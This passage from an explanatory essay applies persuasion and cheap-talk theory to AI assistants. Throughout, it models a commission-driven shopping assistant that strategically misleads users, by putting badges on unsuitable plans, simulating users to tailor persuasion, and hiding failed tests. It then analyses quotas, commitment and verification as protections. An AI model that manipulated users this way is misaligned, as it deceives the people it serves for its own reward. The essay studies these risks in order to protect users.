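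Her expected score is then at most (n + R0)/2, halfway between her score without the AI (R0) and a perfect score (n). She can always get at least half the bits right from the prior, so R0 is at least n/2, and the AI can raise her score by a factor of at most 3/2.

The proof combines two facts. The first is that a high score for the AI limits the user's score. If a bit is 1, she and the AI together score 2 points when she guesses 1 and none when she guesses 0. If the bit is 0, they score 1 point between them whatever she guesses. Their combined score on a bit is therefore at most 1 plus the value of the bit, and their expected combined score over the whole string is at most n plus the expected number of ones.

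Second, the AI can always secure a fairly high score. It can draw another string at random from the prior and show her both strings without telling her which is real. Where both have a 0, she knows the bit is 0. Where they differ, the odds are even, and she guesses 1. For a bit that is 1 with probability p, she guesses 1 with probability 2p − p², which is at least 1.5p when p is at most one half. The AI's best scheme must do at least as well in total.

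Subtracting the AI's score from the combined score leaves her, for each such bit, at most

1 + p − 1.5p = 1 − p/2

From the prior alone she would have scored 1 − p, so at best the AI halves her expected errors. The same halving holds for bits that are more likely to be 1, and adding up all the bits gives the ceiling. (The bound holds for the total. A scheme can do better than this on one bit if it does worse on another.)

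If the bits are independent, the user gains nothing. The AI can apply the badge scheme separately to every bit that is probably 0 and recommend 1 on all the others, which leaves her with R0. Yachbes and Tardos extend this to bits that are nearly independent. If every string is at least (1 − η) times as likely as it would be with independent bits, she gains at most ηn points. With ten bits and η = 0.05, she gains at most half a point.

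Correlation between the bits can help the user. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six-bit strings under which she expects 3.1 correct guesses without the AI and 3.9 under its best scheme, about 1.26 times as many. One of the AI's messages narrows the string down to 100101 or 100110. She then knows the first four bits, including two zeros that the AI would rather have kept in doubt. If the bits were independent and each had the same probability of being 1, the AI would score 5.8. With the correlations it scores 5, and she gains the 0.8 points that it loses. Correlation may similarly protect a shopper when a plan's features tend to be good or bad together, because the AI then cannot cast doubt on each weakness separately.

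These figures are upper limits, and a low one would be bad for the user. She is guaranteed only R0, so a ratio of 3/2 does not mean that a misaligned AI will make her 50% more accurate. For a single bit with probability 0.3, the upper limit is 0.85, but she actually gets 0.7. Yachbes and Tardos leave open where the true maximum ratio lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and what happens in their game with several AIs. Collina and colleagues find in a different model that competition can help the user.

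### Giving the AI a stake in the user's payoff

As shown above, the shopping assistant switches to full disclosure only once selling an unsuitable plan is worse for it than not selling. Suppose its developer trains it with a reward of 1 for a sale, plus w whenever the user makes the right choice. The assistant then switches at w = 1, so at w = 0.9 the user still makes the right choice only 70 percent of the time.

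Jakobsen proves that when a sender puts more weight on the receiver's payoff, the receiver's expected payoff stays the same or rises in every decision problem. This is because the payoff from the user's best action is a convex function of her beliefs, so adding a multiple of it makes the AI's value function more convex. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) identifies a coarse form of increased convexity as exactly the change that never leads a sender to choose a strictly less informative scheme.

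Moving the AI's preferences toward the user's can only help her, but she may get worse information if her preferences move toward the AI's. This is consistent with Kamenica and Gentzkow's finding that closer preferences can reduce communication, because their definition of closer preferences also covers changes on the receiver's side. Suppose the user comes to like the plan more and will buy at a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5. She and the assistant now agree more often, but the assistant needs less evidence to persuade her, so its best scheme puts the badge on 64 percent of unsuitable plans, up from 43 percent.

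### A user who binds herself

The user can also gain by being harder to persuade. If she could commit to buying only at a posterior of at least 0.9, the assistant would have to make its badge that reliable. A third of users (0.3/0.9) would then buy, and a tenth of those buyers would be wrong. Everyone who skipped would be right, so the user would be right 96.7 percent of the time. With a threshold of t, she is wrong with probability 0.3(1 − t)/t, which falls from 30 percent at t = 0.5 to zero at t = 1.

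She does have to commit in advance to refusing, because once a badge gives her a posterior of 0.6 she would prefer to buy, and an assistant that expects her to give in has no reason to offer anything better. A company could commit through a purchasing policy, but a person shopping alone may find this difficult.

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when both sides can commit and one action is always the worst for the sender, full disclosure is an equilibrium, because the receiver can threaten to take that action whenever she is left in any doubt. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives a milder condition, in which a receiver who commits first might follow the sender only if the sender's scheme gives her at least as high a payoff as the sender gets. That condition would not help the shopper, who already gets 0.7 to the assistant's 0.6.

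A user's threat not to buy unless she is confident enough works badly when she doesn't know what evidence the AI has. Suppose the AI's data show either that the plan definitely doesn't suit her or that there is an 85 percent chance it does. If she commits to buying only when the chance is at least 90 percent, she never buys and is right 70 percent of the time. With a threshold of 85 percent, she would have been right about 95 percent of the time.

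Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, look for a rule that avoids this problem. In their model, the sender's payoff is the receiver's payoff plus a bias that depends only on the receiver's action. One example is a generative AI agent whose post-training rewards depend on the style of its output and not on the underlying state. They recommend a quota, which fixes in advance how often the receiver will take each action, so that the sender's information determines only when she takes it.

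For example, a firm that buys software through an assistant could commit to accepting exactly 30 percent of the plans it is offered. The assistant's total sales then no longer depend on its scheme, so if the assistant puts any weight on the firm's being right, it does best to disclose which 30 percent are suitable. The commitment works even for a very small w, where giving the AI a stake in the user's payoff achieved nothing by itself.

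With a quota, the firm can do worse than it would without the assistant. If the assistant has no data, the firm must still buy 30 percent of the plans at random, and it is right only 58 percent of the time. Bergemann and colleagues nevertheless prove that a quota is the best rule for a receiver who knows neither the sender's bias nor its data and wants to minimize her worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between her actual payoff and the most she could have achieved had she known both. In the running example, the best quota is 22.5 percent, which limits the firm's regret to at most 9 percentage points. If the firm instead responds to each message in its own interest, its regret can reach 30 points.

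A cap is a looser form of quota. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) gives the example of a professor who praises two former students equally until the hiring committee says it can interview only one, and then admits that one is a bit stronger. Similarly, if the shopper can buy only 40 percent of the plans she is offered, an assistant that even slightly prefers suitable sales will recommend all the suitable plans and fill the remaining 10 percent with unsuitable ones. The shopper then makes the right choice 90 percent of the time.

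Su and colleagues prove that, with two states and two actions, a tighter cap never hurts such a user, as long as she could still act correctly if she knew the state. They assume that, whichever action she takes, the AI prefers that it be the right one for her. Without that assumption, a cap can make her slightly worse off.

With three states, a cap can hurt the receiver even when the assumption holds. In one example, limiting the sender's favorite action to half of all cases lowers the receiver's payoff from 3 to about 2.83. The cap prevents the sender from recommending its favorite action in some cases of the middle state. The sender instead mixes these with cases of the third state, which it fully disclosed without the cap, to persuade her to take its second favorite action.

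### Personalization and simulated users

A user who cannot bind herself may still gain if the AI mistakes her for someone more skeptical. Suppose half the users buy at a posterior of 0.5 and the other half only at 0.9, perhaps because a bad purchase would cost them more. An assistant that can tell the groups apart sells to 60 percent of the first and a third of the second, or 46.7 percent overall. If it cannot tell them apart, it must use one scheme for everyone. Aiming for 0.5 persuades only the first group, so it sells to 30 percent of all users. The assistant does better by aiming for 0.9, which sells to a third of both groups.

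Without personalization, users in the easily persuaded group get a badge designed for skeptics and are right 96.7 percent of the time. Personalization brings them back down to 70 percent. The skeptics gain nothing either way, because the badge leaves them indifferent. Without personalization, they protect the others only if they make up at least four ninths of users. Below that share, the assistant does better to design the badge for the other group and aim for 0.5.

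An AI that can predict users' behavior does not need to ask them how skeptical they are. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023), each receiver has private information about whether a product is good, so she starts with her own belief about how likely that is. Before committing to a scheme, the sender can question a simulation of her, which might be a model trained on her purchase history or a language model prompted to act like her. If an AI agent represents the receiver, the sender may be able to simulate the agent directly.

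Each question to the simulation specifies a scheme and a message, and the answer is whether the user would buy. With two states and two actions, the answer shows whether her initial belief is above a certain threshold. Each answer can split the remaining possibilities in two, so K questions can separate users into up to 2^K groups. Harris and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for choosing the questions. The best first question may have a smaller immediate benefit than another but make later questions more useful.

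Harris and colleagues give an example with five types of user, whose initial beliefs are 0.5 (20 percent of users), 0.4 (1 percent), 0.3 (39 percent), 0.2 (20 percent) and 0.1 (20 percent). They plot only the sender's payoff, but the same schemes also determine how often users are right.

| Questions to the simulation | Users who buy | Users who are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 84.5% |
| One | 48.1% | 80.0% |
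| Three | 56.2% | 71.9% |

Without any advice, 71.9 percent of these users would be right. Three questions are enough to identify every type, and asking them eliminates the users' entire gain from the advice. A single question helps some users and hurts others. The best one separates the three most optimistic types from the two least optimistic. Most users in the first group then get a less reliable badge than before. Users with a belief of 0.2, however, are right 91 percent of the time, up from 80 percent, because the AI now designs their badge to persuade people who are more doubtful than they are.

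The simulation does not have to be exact. Suppose its estimate of a user's belief is off by at most δ, except with probability γ. Harris and colleagues show that the AI can then secure a share 1 − γ of what it would gain with a perfect simulation, less an amount proportional to δ. It does this by assuming each user is slightly more skeptical than the simulation indicates, which leaves the user a small part of the gain.

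## When the AI cannot bind itself to a scheme

Under its best scheme, the shopping assistant leaves the badge off 4/7 of unsuitable plans, and the badge persuades users only because they know this. Suppose instead that the assistant isn't bound to the scheme and decides whether to show the badge after seeing the data on a plan. Its payoff from a sale is 1 whether or not the plan suits the user, so it shows the badge every time. Users expect this, so they ignore the badge and skip the plan, and sales fall from 60 percent to zero.

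When the AI cannot commit to a scheme, the model becomes one of cheap talk. The sender learns the state and then chooses a message that the receiver cannot verify and that does not itself affect either side's payoff. The sender has a strategy for choosing messages, and the receiver has one for responding to them. In equilibrium, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

A richer set of messages would not help the assistant. If one message led to more purchases than another, the assistant would never send the weaker one, so every message it sends must lead to purchases equally often. The posteriors average to 0.3, so at least one message leaves the user at 0.3 or below, where she is sure to skip, and therefore no message leads to a purchase. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) likewise shows that, without commitment, the judge ignores the prosecutor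 and always acquits.

The user makes the right choice 70 percent of the time whether or not the assistant can commit, so in this example only the assistant is worse off when it can't. It loses even the sales of suitable plans, which both sides would have wanted.

A large enough stake in the user's payoff can replace commitment. If the assistant's reward for each right choice she makes exceeds its reward for a sale, it gains more if she skips an unsuitable plan than if she buys it, so it can tell her the truth and she can believe it. With a smaller stake, its messages remain uninformative.

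### Every message must pay the same

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, work out how much a sender with state-independent preferences can get from cheap talk in general. Such a sender ranks messages only by the receiver's response, and ranks them the same way in every state. It is therefore willing to send two different messages only if it values the receiver's responses to them equally.

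This changes the geometry. A committed sender can join any two points on the graph of its value function, but under cheap talk it can join only points of equal height, so the lines must be flat. The best payoff is then the height, at the prior, of the quasiconcave envelope, the lowest quasiconcave function lying on or above the value function. (A function is quasiconcave if, between any two points, it never drops below the lower of their two values.)

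The value of commitment is the gap between the concave and quasiconcave envelopes of the value function. In the running example, the value function never falls as the user's belief rises, so it is already quasiconcave and equals its quasiconcave envelope. At the prior of 0.3, the quasiconcave envelope is 0 and the concave envelope is 0.6, so commitment is worth 0.6.

### An assistant with two products to sell

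Cheap talk can work when the assistant has more than one thing to sell. Lipnowski and Ravid's example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms applies directly to shopping. Suppose exactly one of two products, A and B, suits the user, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The assistant earns 1 if she buys A, 2 if she buys B and nothing if she buys neither. The user's payoffs, taken from Steg, Garashli and colleagues' *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023), are 4 for the right product, 0 for the wrong one and 3 for buying neither. She therefore buys a product only if the probability that it is the right one is at least 3/4.

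If the assistant stays silent, she buys nothing. It cannot simply name the right product either, because "B" would pay 2 and "A" only 1, so it would always say "B". The best equilibrium makes "B" less reliable:

1. When B is right, the assistant says "B".
2. When A is right, it says "A" two thirds of the time and "B" one third of the time.
3. A user who sees "A" knows that A is right and buys it, which pays the assistant 1.
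4. A user who sees "B" has a posterior of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 3/4 that B is right. She is indifferent between buying B and buying nothing, and she buys it half the time. "B" therefore also pays the assistant 1 on average.

Both messages give the assistant the same expected payoff, so it has no reason to depart from this pattern. With commitment, its best scheme sends the same messages with the same probabilities. The only difference is that the user then buys B every time she sees "B", which raises the assistant's expected payoff to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. Without commitment, she cannot follow "B" every time, because the assistant would then say "B" in every case.

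| | Assistant's expected payoff | User's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 3 |
| Cheap talk, best equilibrium for the assistant | 1 | 3.33 |
| Commitment to full disclosure | 1.5 | 4 |
| Commitment to the best scheme | 1.67 | 3.33 |

Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general version of this construction. If the worst message in a scheme gives the sender at least as high a payoff as silence, the sender can get that message's payoff in a cheap-talk equilibrium. It makes the messages with higher payoffs less informative until their payoffs fall to the same level. In the example, the worst message under full disclosure is "A", with a payoff of 1. The sender cannot do better, because it cannot raise its payoff from bad news. An assistant that sells a single product has nothing else to sell when the news is bad, which is why the scheme in the running example fails completely.

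If an assistant earns the same commission on every product, users can believe it when it names the best one, even if nobody can check how it chooses its recommendations. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a seller wants to sell any one of several products, and the buyer privately knows how good her alternative is. Suppose there are two products, and the value of each product and of the alternative is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer then buys half the time without advice and two thirds of the time if the seller tells her which product is better. The seller could not raise that probability by committing to a scheme in advance.

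These equilibria depend on exact indifference, which may seem too fragile to hold in real products. In the two-product case, the assistant can also get any payoff between 0 and 1 in some equilibrium. Steg and colleagues show that the intermediate payoffs disappear for almost any small change that makes the assistant's preferences depend on the state, while the payoff of 1 survives some of these changes. For example, it survives if selling B pays slightly more when B is the right product, but this equilibrium breaks down if selling B pays slightly less in that case.

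The user may also have a little information of her own, such as a friend's opinion. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) proves for two states that the sender's best equilibrium survives this if and only if it involves no communication or one of its messages reveals a state for certain. The two-product equilibrium meets this condition because the message "A" is always true. If no message reveals the state, the sender must be willing to send both messages in both states. The user's private information then makes the same message worth different amounts in different states, so the sender is no longer willing to do this. In one of the paper's cases, the sender can get a payoff of 3 if the user has no private information, but not if she has any. With commitment, by contrast, a tiny amount of private information reduces the sender's payoff only slightly.

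### An AI that wants slightly more than the user does

Many advisers care about the state but are biased in one direction. In the standard model, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), the user wants to match her action to a state between 0 and 1, while the adviser wants her action to be higher by a fixed bias b. For example, an assistant may know how much storage a user needs and prefer that she buy a bit more. Suppose every amount is equally likely, each party's payoff falls with the square of the distance from their ideal purchase, and b is 0.12. The most the assistant can credibly tell her is whether her need is above or below 0.26, and she then buys the middle of that range, 0.63 or 0.13. At a need of exactly 0.26, the assistant's ideal purchase is 0.38, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers the smaller purchase when her need is below 0.26 and the larger one when it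 is above, so it has no reason to misreport. A smaller bias allows more ranges, up to four when b is 0.04 and seven when b is 0.01.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) argues that cheap talk is a better model of language-model advisers than Bayesian persuasion, because these advisers write after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. In the paper's experiments, eight language models played the adviser and revealed far more than the theory predicts. On a scale where 1 means the messages fully reveal the state, the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. (The average excludes one model that often broke the required format.) Most models reported the state plus their bias, so a user who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state.

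Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. But when told how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. These models could apply the strategic solution but did not do so without the hint. The cheap-talk results therefore describe what a strategic AI would do, and current models may be more informative than such an AI.

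### When commitment is worth having

Kamenica and Lin show that, with finitely many states and actions, a sender gains from commitment exactly when the committed sender needs to randomize, meaning that every best scheme sometimes sends different messages in the same state. The shopping assistant's best scheme randomizes, since it puts the badge on 3/7 of unsuitable plans, so commitment must be valuable to it. The theorem holds generically, that is, with probability one if all the payoffs are drawn at random.

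One half of the proof starts from an optimal scheme that does not randomize. Generically, the user strictly prefers the action she takes after each message, so she would still take it if the message became very slightly less reliable. If the sender preferred, in some state, the action that follows a different message, it could do better by sending that message in that state with a tiny probability, without changing any of her responses. Since the scheme is already optimal, there can be no such state. The sender therefore prefers the assigned message in every state and would send the same messages without commitment.

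For the other half, suppose a cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender as much as commitment would. If the user mixed between two actions after some message, both sides would have to be indifferent between those actions at the same belief. Generically, the sender could then do better by splitting that belief into two nearby ones at which the user is still indifferent but the sender is not, so the user doesn't mix. Since the sender is generically never indifferent between two actions in a given state, any two messages it sends in the same state must lead to the same action. Merging such messages gives an equally good scheme that does not randomize.

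This test is useful because cheap-talk equilibria are hard to find. Kamenica and Lin cite a proof that it is NP-hard even to tell whether a sender can do better than sending uninformative messages. An analyst can instead find the best committed scheme with a linear program and check whether it randomizes.

Commitment would still have value if randomization were forbidden. A shopping assistant that had to treat all unsuitable plans alike would disclose everything and sell to 30 percent of users, which is better than selling to none. The gains from commitment and randomization are also unrelated in size. Kamenica and Lin construct cases in which commitment is very valuable and randomization adds almost nothing, and cases in which the reverse is true.

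Randomizing does not require chance. In Kamenica and Lin's example, a school that grades its students for employers can give two equally able students different grades based on attributes that matter to neither the school nor the employers. Similarly, the assistant could use the last digit of each plan's product code to choose which unsuitable plans get the badge. Generically, therefore, a company that gains by binding its assistant to a rule would want one that treats cases differently even when they are the same in every relevant respect.

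If the user has n actions and every payoff is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, commitment has no value in at least 1/n^n of cases. This lower bound is 1 in 4 for two actions and 1 in 27 for three, and the share approaches it as the number of states grows. The formula comes from considering a sender that asks for its favorite action in each state. Each of the n requests has a 1/n chance of being the user's best choice, given the states in which the sender makes it. If the user is willing to follow all of them, the sender gets its favorite action in every state without commitment.

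These shares describe random payoffs, but the interests of companies and customers are not random. The user also doesn't necessarily do well when commitment has no value. If the plan suited her with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, she would buy it without advice, so the assistant would not need commitment and would tell her nothing.

### A scheme that the AI follows only some of the time

Real commitment may lie between full commitment and none. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a sender that announces an official scheme but follows it only with probability c. Otherwise, the sender looks at the state and sends whatever message it likes. The receiver knows c but cannot tell whether a given message came from the scheme. For the shopping assistant, 1 − c might be the probability that a sales team has overridden the published recommendation policy.

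Whenever it is free to choose, the assistant shows the badge. If the official scheme puts the badge on a share y of unsuitable plans, the share that actually carry it is

cy + (1 − c)

The user buys only if at most 3/7 of unsuitable plans carry the badge. The assistant can still reach exactly 3/7 by making the official scheme stricter, with y = 1 − 4/(7c). As c falls, y falls too, reaching zero at c = 4/7, where the official scheme discloses everything and cannot become stricter. If c is any lower, more than 3/7 of unsuitable plans carry the badge under any official scheme, and nobody buys.

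| Probability c that the AI follows the scheme | Official rule for unsuitable plans | Unsuitable plans that carry the badge | Users who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Badge on 3/7 | 43% | 60% |
| 0.8 | Badge on 2/7 | 43% | 60% |
| 4/7, or about 0.57 | No badge | 43% | 60% |
| 0.5 | No badge | 50% | 0% |

The assistant loses nothing as c falls to 4/7, then loses everything once c drops below it. An auditor who read only the official rule could be badly misled. At c = 4/7 the rule is perfectly honest, yet half of the plans with a badge are unsuitable, the same share as under full commitment to the 3/7 scheme.

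Lipnowski and colleagues show that such sudden drops are common. For a sender with state-independent preferences, a drop occurs at some prior and some level of c unless full disclosure would get the sender its favorite outcome in every state. But drops right next to full commitment are rare, so the results for a committed sender are usually a good guide to one that almost always follows its scheme, though they may be a poor guide to one that follows it half the time.

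In general, partial commitment also limits the payoff a sender can get from its official messages. If one message gave a higher payoff than all the others, the sender would use it whenever it was free to choose, which would make the message less credible. Lipnowski and colleagues therefore find the sender's best payoff by capping the value function at its payoff when it is free to choose, and then taking the concave envelope of the capped function.

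### Users who gain from weaker commitment

In the running example, the user is right 70 percent of the time at every level of c. In other cases, the receiver does better when the sender is less credible. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a national leader who wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment (2 units) earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one. A small investment (1 unit) earns 0.75 or loses 0.25. The firm makes the large investment if it puts the probability of a good economy at 3/4 or more, the small one if it puts it at least at 1/4 but below 3/4, and neither if it puts it below 1/4.

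If the bank is fully independent, the leader's best report leaves the firm with a posterior of either 3/4 or 1/4. The firm always invests something and gains nothing from the report. If the leader can interfere a third of the time, the firm would not trust good news from that report enough to make a large investment, so the leader has to commission a fully revealing report. Good news then raises the firm's posterior to exactly 3/4, even allowing for interference, and after bad news the firm knows for certain not to invest.

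| Probability that the bank follows the official report | Firm's average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 |

The firm gains only in a narrow range. Below 2/3, no report can persuade the firm to make a large investment, so the leader gives it no information.

This can happen only because the committed leader's bad news was vague. A posterior of 1/4 still leaves the firm willing to make a small investment, and a less credible leader has to make its bad news clearer to keep its good news believable. A user who sees no badge from the shopping assistant already knows that the plan doesn't suit her, so the assistant has nothing more to reveal when its credibility weakens.

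Commitment can also cause a measure meant to protect users to harm them. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) studies a platform that recommends either a safe product or a risky one that earns it more. Users can check a recommendation at a cost that varies from user to user. Suppose the risky product earns the platform twice as much as the safe one. Without commitment, the platform keeps adding bad risky products to its recommendations until recommending one more would earn it no more than recommending the safe product. This happens when half of users accept the recommendation without checking. If checking becomes cheaper for everyone, the platform has to recommend fewer bad products to keep that half from checking.

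Gao and Ma find that when the platform can commit, making recommendations easier to check can increase false recommendations and leave users worse off overall. The platform weighs the users it might persuade not to check against those who will never check. Easier checking can leave so few users on the borderline between checking and not checking that the platform stops trying to keep their trust and exploits those who never check more. This can happen when checking is very hard for a few users, or when the population mixes sophisticated and naive users. A regulator who wanted to make recommendations easier to check would therefore need to know how the difficulty of checking varies between users and whether the platform can commit.

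### The committed payoff as an upper bound

Some senders can get the committed payoff without formal commitment. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, shows that a sender with state-independent preferences can do so over a long relationship if the receiver enforces a quota for each message. If the shopping assistant can use its badge on only 60 percent of plans, it earns the same whichever plans carry the badge, so it is willing to follow the 3/7 scheme. This result depends on the definition of equilibrium, and Jain cites earlier work that uses a stricter definition and finds no gain from repetition. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, show that a sender that can hide evidence but not fake it can also get the committed payoff. A reputation for honesty can have a similar effect.

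Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that none of these senders can get more than the committed payoff. Their proof covers cheap talk, verifiable disclosure, costly signals and messages that lower the sender's payoff when false. It merges messages, as in the earlier argument that a scheme needs only recommendations. For any equilibrium of such a game, a committed sender could replace all the messages that lead to one action with a recommendation of that action, made in each state with those messages' combined probability. The receiver would follow it, so the committed sender would get at least as much as the original one.

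An analyst can use this bound without knowing whether an AI has committed to a scheme. Say the plan suits 30 percent of users, and they know that figure. If they update correctly and buy only when their posterior probability that the plan suits them is at least one half, no assistant can sell it to more than 60 percent of them by communication alone. If 75 percent bought it, at least one of these assumptions would have to be false. For example, the users might be misreading the assistant's messages, or the assistant might be changing what they want.

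## Whether a deployed AI system is a committed sender

A language model's weights and instructions determine how likely it is to give each possible reply to any input, and the developer sets both before a conversation starts. A deployed assistant therefore has a signaling scheme. Many users encounter the same scheme, so they can learn how far to trust it from their own and others' experience. Collina and colleagues treat deployment as commitment and assume that the user knows every AI's conversation rule before she chooses how to respond. In one version of their model, she evaluates all the AIs first and then uses only the best one, as a hospital might try several products before signing a contract.

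Unlike a human salesperson, who can break a promise to be frank when a commission is at stake, an assistant with fixed weights can't abandon its scheme, but that scheme may be a bad one. Suppose the developer trains the shopping assistant on sales to users who currently trust the badge. Each additional badge then increases sales, so training pushes the assistant toward putting a badge on every plan, as an uncommitted sender would. Training would settle on badges for 3/7 of unsuitable plans only if it accounted for users' later loss of trust, which doesn't appear in the sales figures until they have noticed the change.

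### What deployment leaves open

*Information Bargaining* treats choosing a scheme, disclosing it and following it as separate steps of commitment. Deployment settles the choice of scheme in advance but doesn't disclose the scheme to the user. Even if the developer published the weights, hardly anyone could work out from them how often the assistant recommends an unsuitable plan.

The buyer can learn the scheme from experience only slowly. Under the assistant's best scheme, half of the plans with a badge suit her. If the assistant began to put the badge on 60 percent of unsuitable plans instead of 43 percent, only 42 percent of plans with a badge would suit her, and she would do better to ignore it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this change with a standard statistical test, she would have to buy about 280 plans. Users of a popular assistant together make that many purchases quickly,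 but other people's experience is a poor guide if the assistant treats each user differently.

Deployment also doesn't guarantee that the scheme stays the same. Developers replace models, often under the same product name, and can change instructions overnight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's models follow its published rules along with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A shop can therefore use a new instruction to change what its assistant recommends, without changing the model's weights, and the shopper may never see that instruction.

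Occasional overrides of this kind may not matter much. In the analysis of partial commitment, the shopping assistant sold just as much when it followed its official scheme only four times in seven. Users are worse off if a developer waits until they trust the assistant and then changes the scheme for everyone, because their experience of the old scheme misleads them about the new one.

### Publishing how often the AI recommends

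*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender whose audience can see how often it sends each message but cannot see its scheme. Many universities, for example, publish their grade distributions, but outsiders cannot see how each student got their grade. The sender can secretly reassign messages among cases as long as the totals stay the same. Lin and Liu call a scheme credible if no such reassignment would raise the sender's payoff.

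For a sender with state-independent preferences, every scheme is credible. A visible total works like the quota on badges described earlier. Moving a badge from one plan to another leaves the assistant's sales unchanged, so the assistant has no reason to depart from the 3/7 scheme. It could sell more by adding badges if users kept buying, but users would see the higher total and could treat the badge as uninformative.

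This reasoning fails when the sender cares which cases get the favorable message. In Lin and Liu's main example, 30 percent of a dealer's used cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The dealer gets 2 for any car he sells, while an unsold car is worth 1 to him if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If he passed all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, he would get 1.2 per car on average. By secretly failing every good car and passing 6/7 of the bad ones, he could keep the pass rate at 60 percent and get 1.5. Buyers who foresee this don't trust a pass, and Lin and Liu show that no credible scheme sells any cars.

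In a contrasting example, a school gets a payoff of 2 for placing an able student in a job and 1 for placing a weak one. The school would lose by giving an able student's pass to a weak student, so the best scheme it could choose under commitment is credible.

| Sender | Gain from a "yes" in the good state | Gain from a "yes" in the bad state | Is the 3/7 scheme credible if the totals are visible? |
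|---|---|---|---|
| School | 2 | 1 | Yes, because swaps lower its payoff |
| Shopping assistant | 1 | 1 | Yes, because swaps make no difference |
| Used-car dealer | 1 | 2 | No, because swaps raise his payoff |

A commercial assistant's place in this table depends on how the company earns its money. A flat commission on every sale gives the assistant the incentives in the middle row. If unhappy customers cancel and get refunds, sales that suit the customer are worth more to the company, and the assistant resembles the school. But a company that sells unlimited plans may earn the most from customers who hardly use them, and its assistant would then resemble the dealer.

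Even a flat commission gives the assistant no incentive to be informative. If users kept buying, it would sell just as much by putting the badge on a random 60 percent of plans, so a small saving from not analyzing the data could lead it to assign badges at random.

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) describes a similar case in finance, a 2002 rule that made US brokerages disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. It cites studies in which "buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total and prices became more responsive to them. The rule followed the dot-com crash, which may explain part of the change. A company could publish the same kind of figure for the products its assistant recommends, though advice in free text is harder to count.

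### Evidence that the user can check

An assistant may also be able to prove what it tells the user, for instance by showing her a clause in a contract. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, consider a sender that has state-independent preferences and makes no commitment. The sender learns the state and can then make any true statement about it, however vague.

In the running example, the assistant can say that the plan suits the user, say that it doesn't, or give a vague answer. It would always prove that a suitable plan is suitable, so users would take a vague answer as a bad sign and skip the plan. The assistant would sell to 30 percent of users, and all users would make the right choice. It could not reach 60 percent by being vague about only 3/7 of unsuitable plans, because if vague answers led users to buy, it would give them for all unsuitable plans,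 and users would stop buying.

When the assistant has finer data, evidence can completely replace commitment. In an earlier example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the user buys if she expects at least 0.7. The best committed scheme recommends every product above 0.4. An uncommitted assistant can achieve the same sales by proving only that each of these products has a quality of at least 0.4. The user then expects 0.7 and buys. The assistant cannot truthfully make this claim about a worse product, and it would gain nothing by being more precise about a better one.

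Titova and Zhang prove that evidence gives the sender its committed payoff if and only if some best committed scheme leads to a definite action in each state and leaves the sender at least as well off in each state as revealing that state would. Kamenica and Lin's test for cheap talk also depends on whether the sender needs to randomize. If the user has two actions and the possible states form a continuous range, a scheme that meets both of Titova and Zhang's conditions always exists. A ban on false statements therefore protects the user completely in the two-state example, but doesn't benefit her when the assistant can choose exactly how vague to be.

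The sender may also produce the evidence itself. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the sender designs and runs tests in private and shows the receiver only the results it chooses. The results are genuine, but the receiver doesn't know how many others exist. The sender can still get the payoff it would get with commitment if it can always run at least one test and the receiver can punish it with a response that it likes no better, in any state, than the actions the committed scheme leads to. Such a response always exists when the sender's preferences don't depend on the state.

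The method for such senders makes each test stricter to allow for results the receiver never sees. Suppose that after each test of a plan, the shopping assistant has a 50 percent chance of being able to run another.

1. It uses a test that every suitable plan passes, along with 3/11, or 27 percent, of unsuitable ones.
2. It repeats the test as often as it can and shows the user a pass if it gets one.
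3. With the repeats, 3/7 of unsuitable plans end up with a pass to show.
4. Taken at face value, a pass means that the plan suits the user with probability 0.61. A user who allows for hidden failures lowers this to 0.5 and still buys.

A developer that publishes some of its own safety or quality evaluations is in a similar position if outsiders don't know how many it ran. Rational readers discount the published results, and their decisions are on average no worse than they would be without those results. Readers who take a passing result at face value will be too confident.

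### Reputation over repeated use

Best and Quigley ask whether a sender's concern for its future credibility can replace a binding promise. In their model, a long-lived seller advises a new customer in each period, and every buyer leaves a review that correctly reports the product's quality with probability p. Their example uses a prior of 1/3, but the same reasoning applies to the shopping assistant example, which uses a prior of 0.3.

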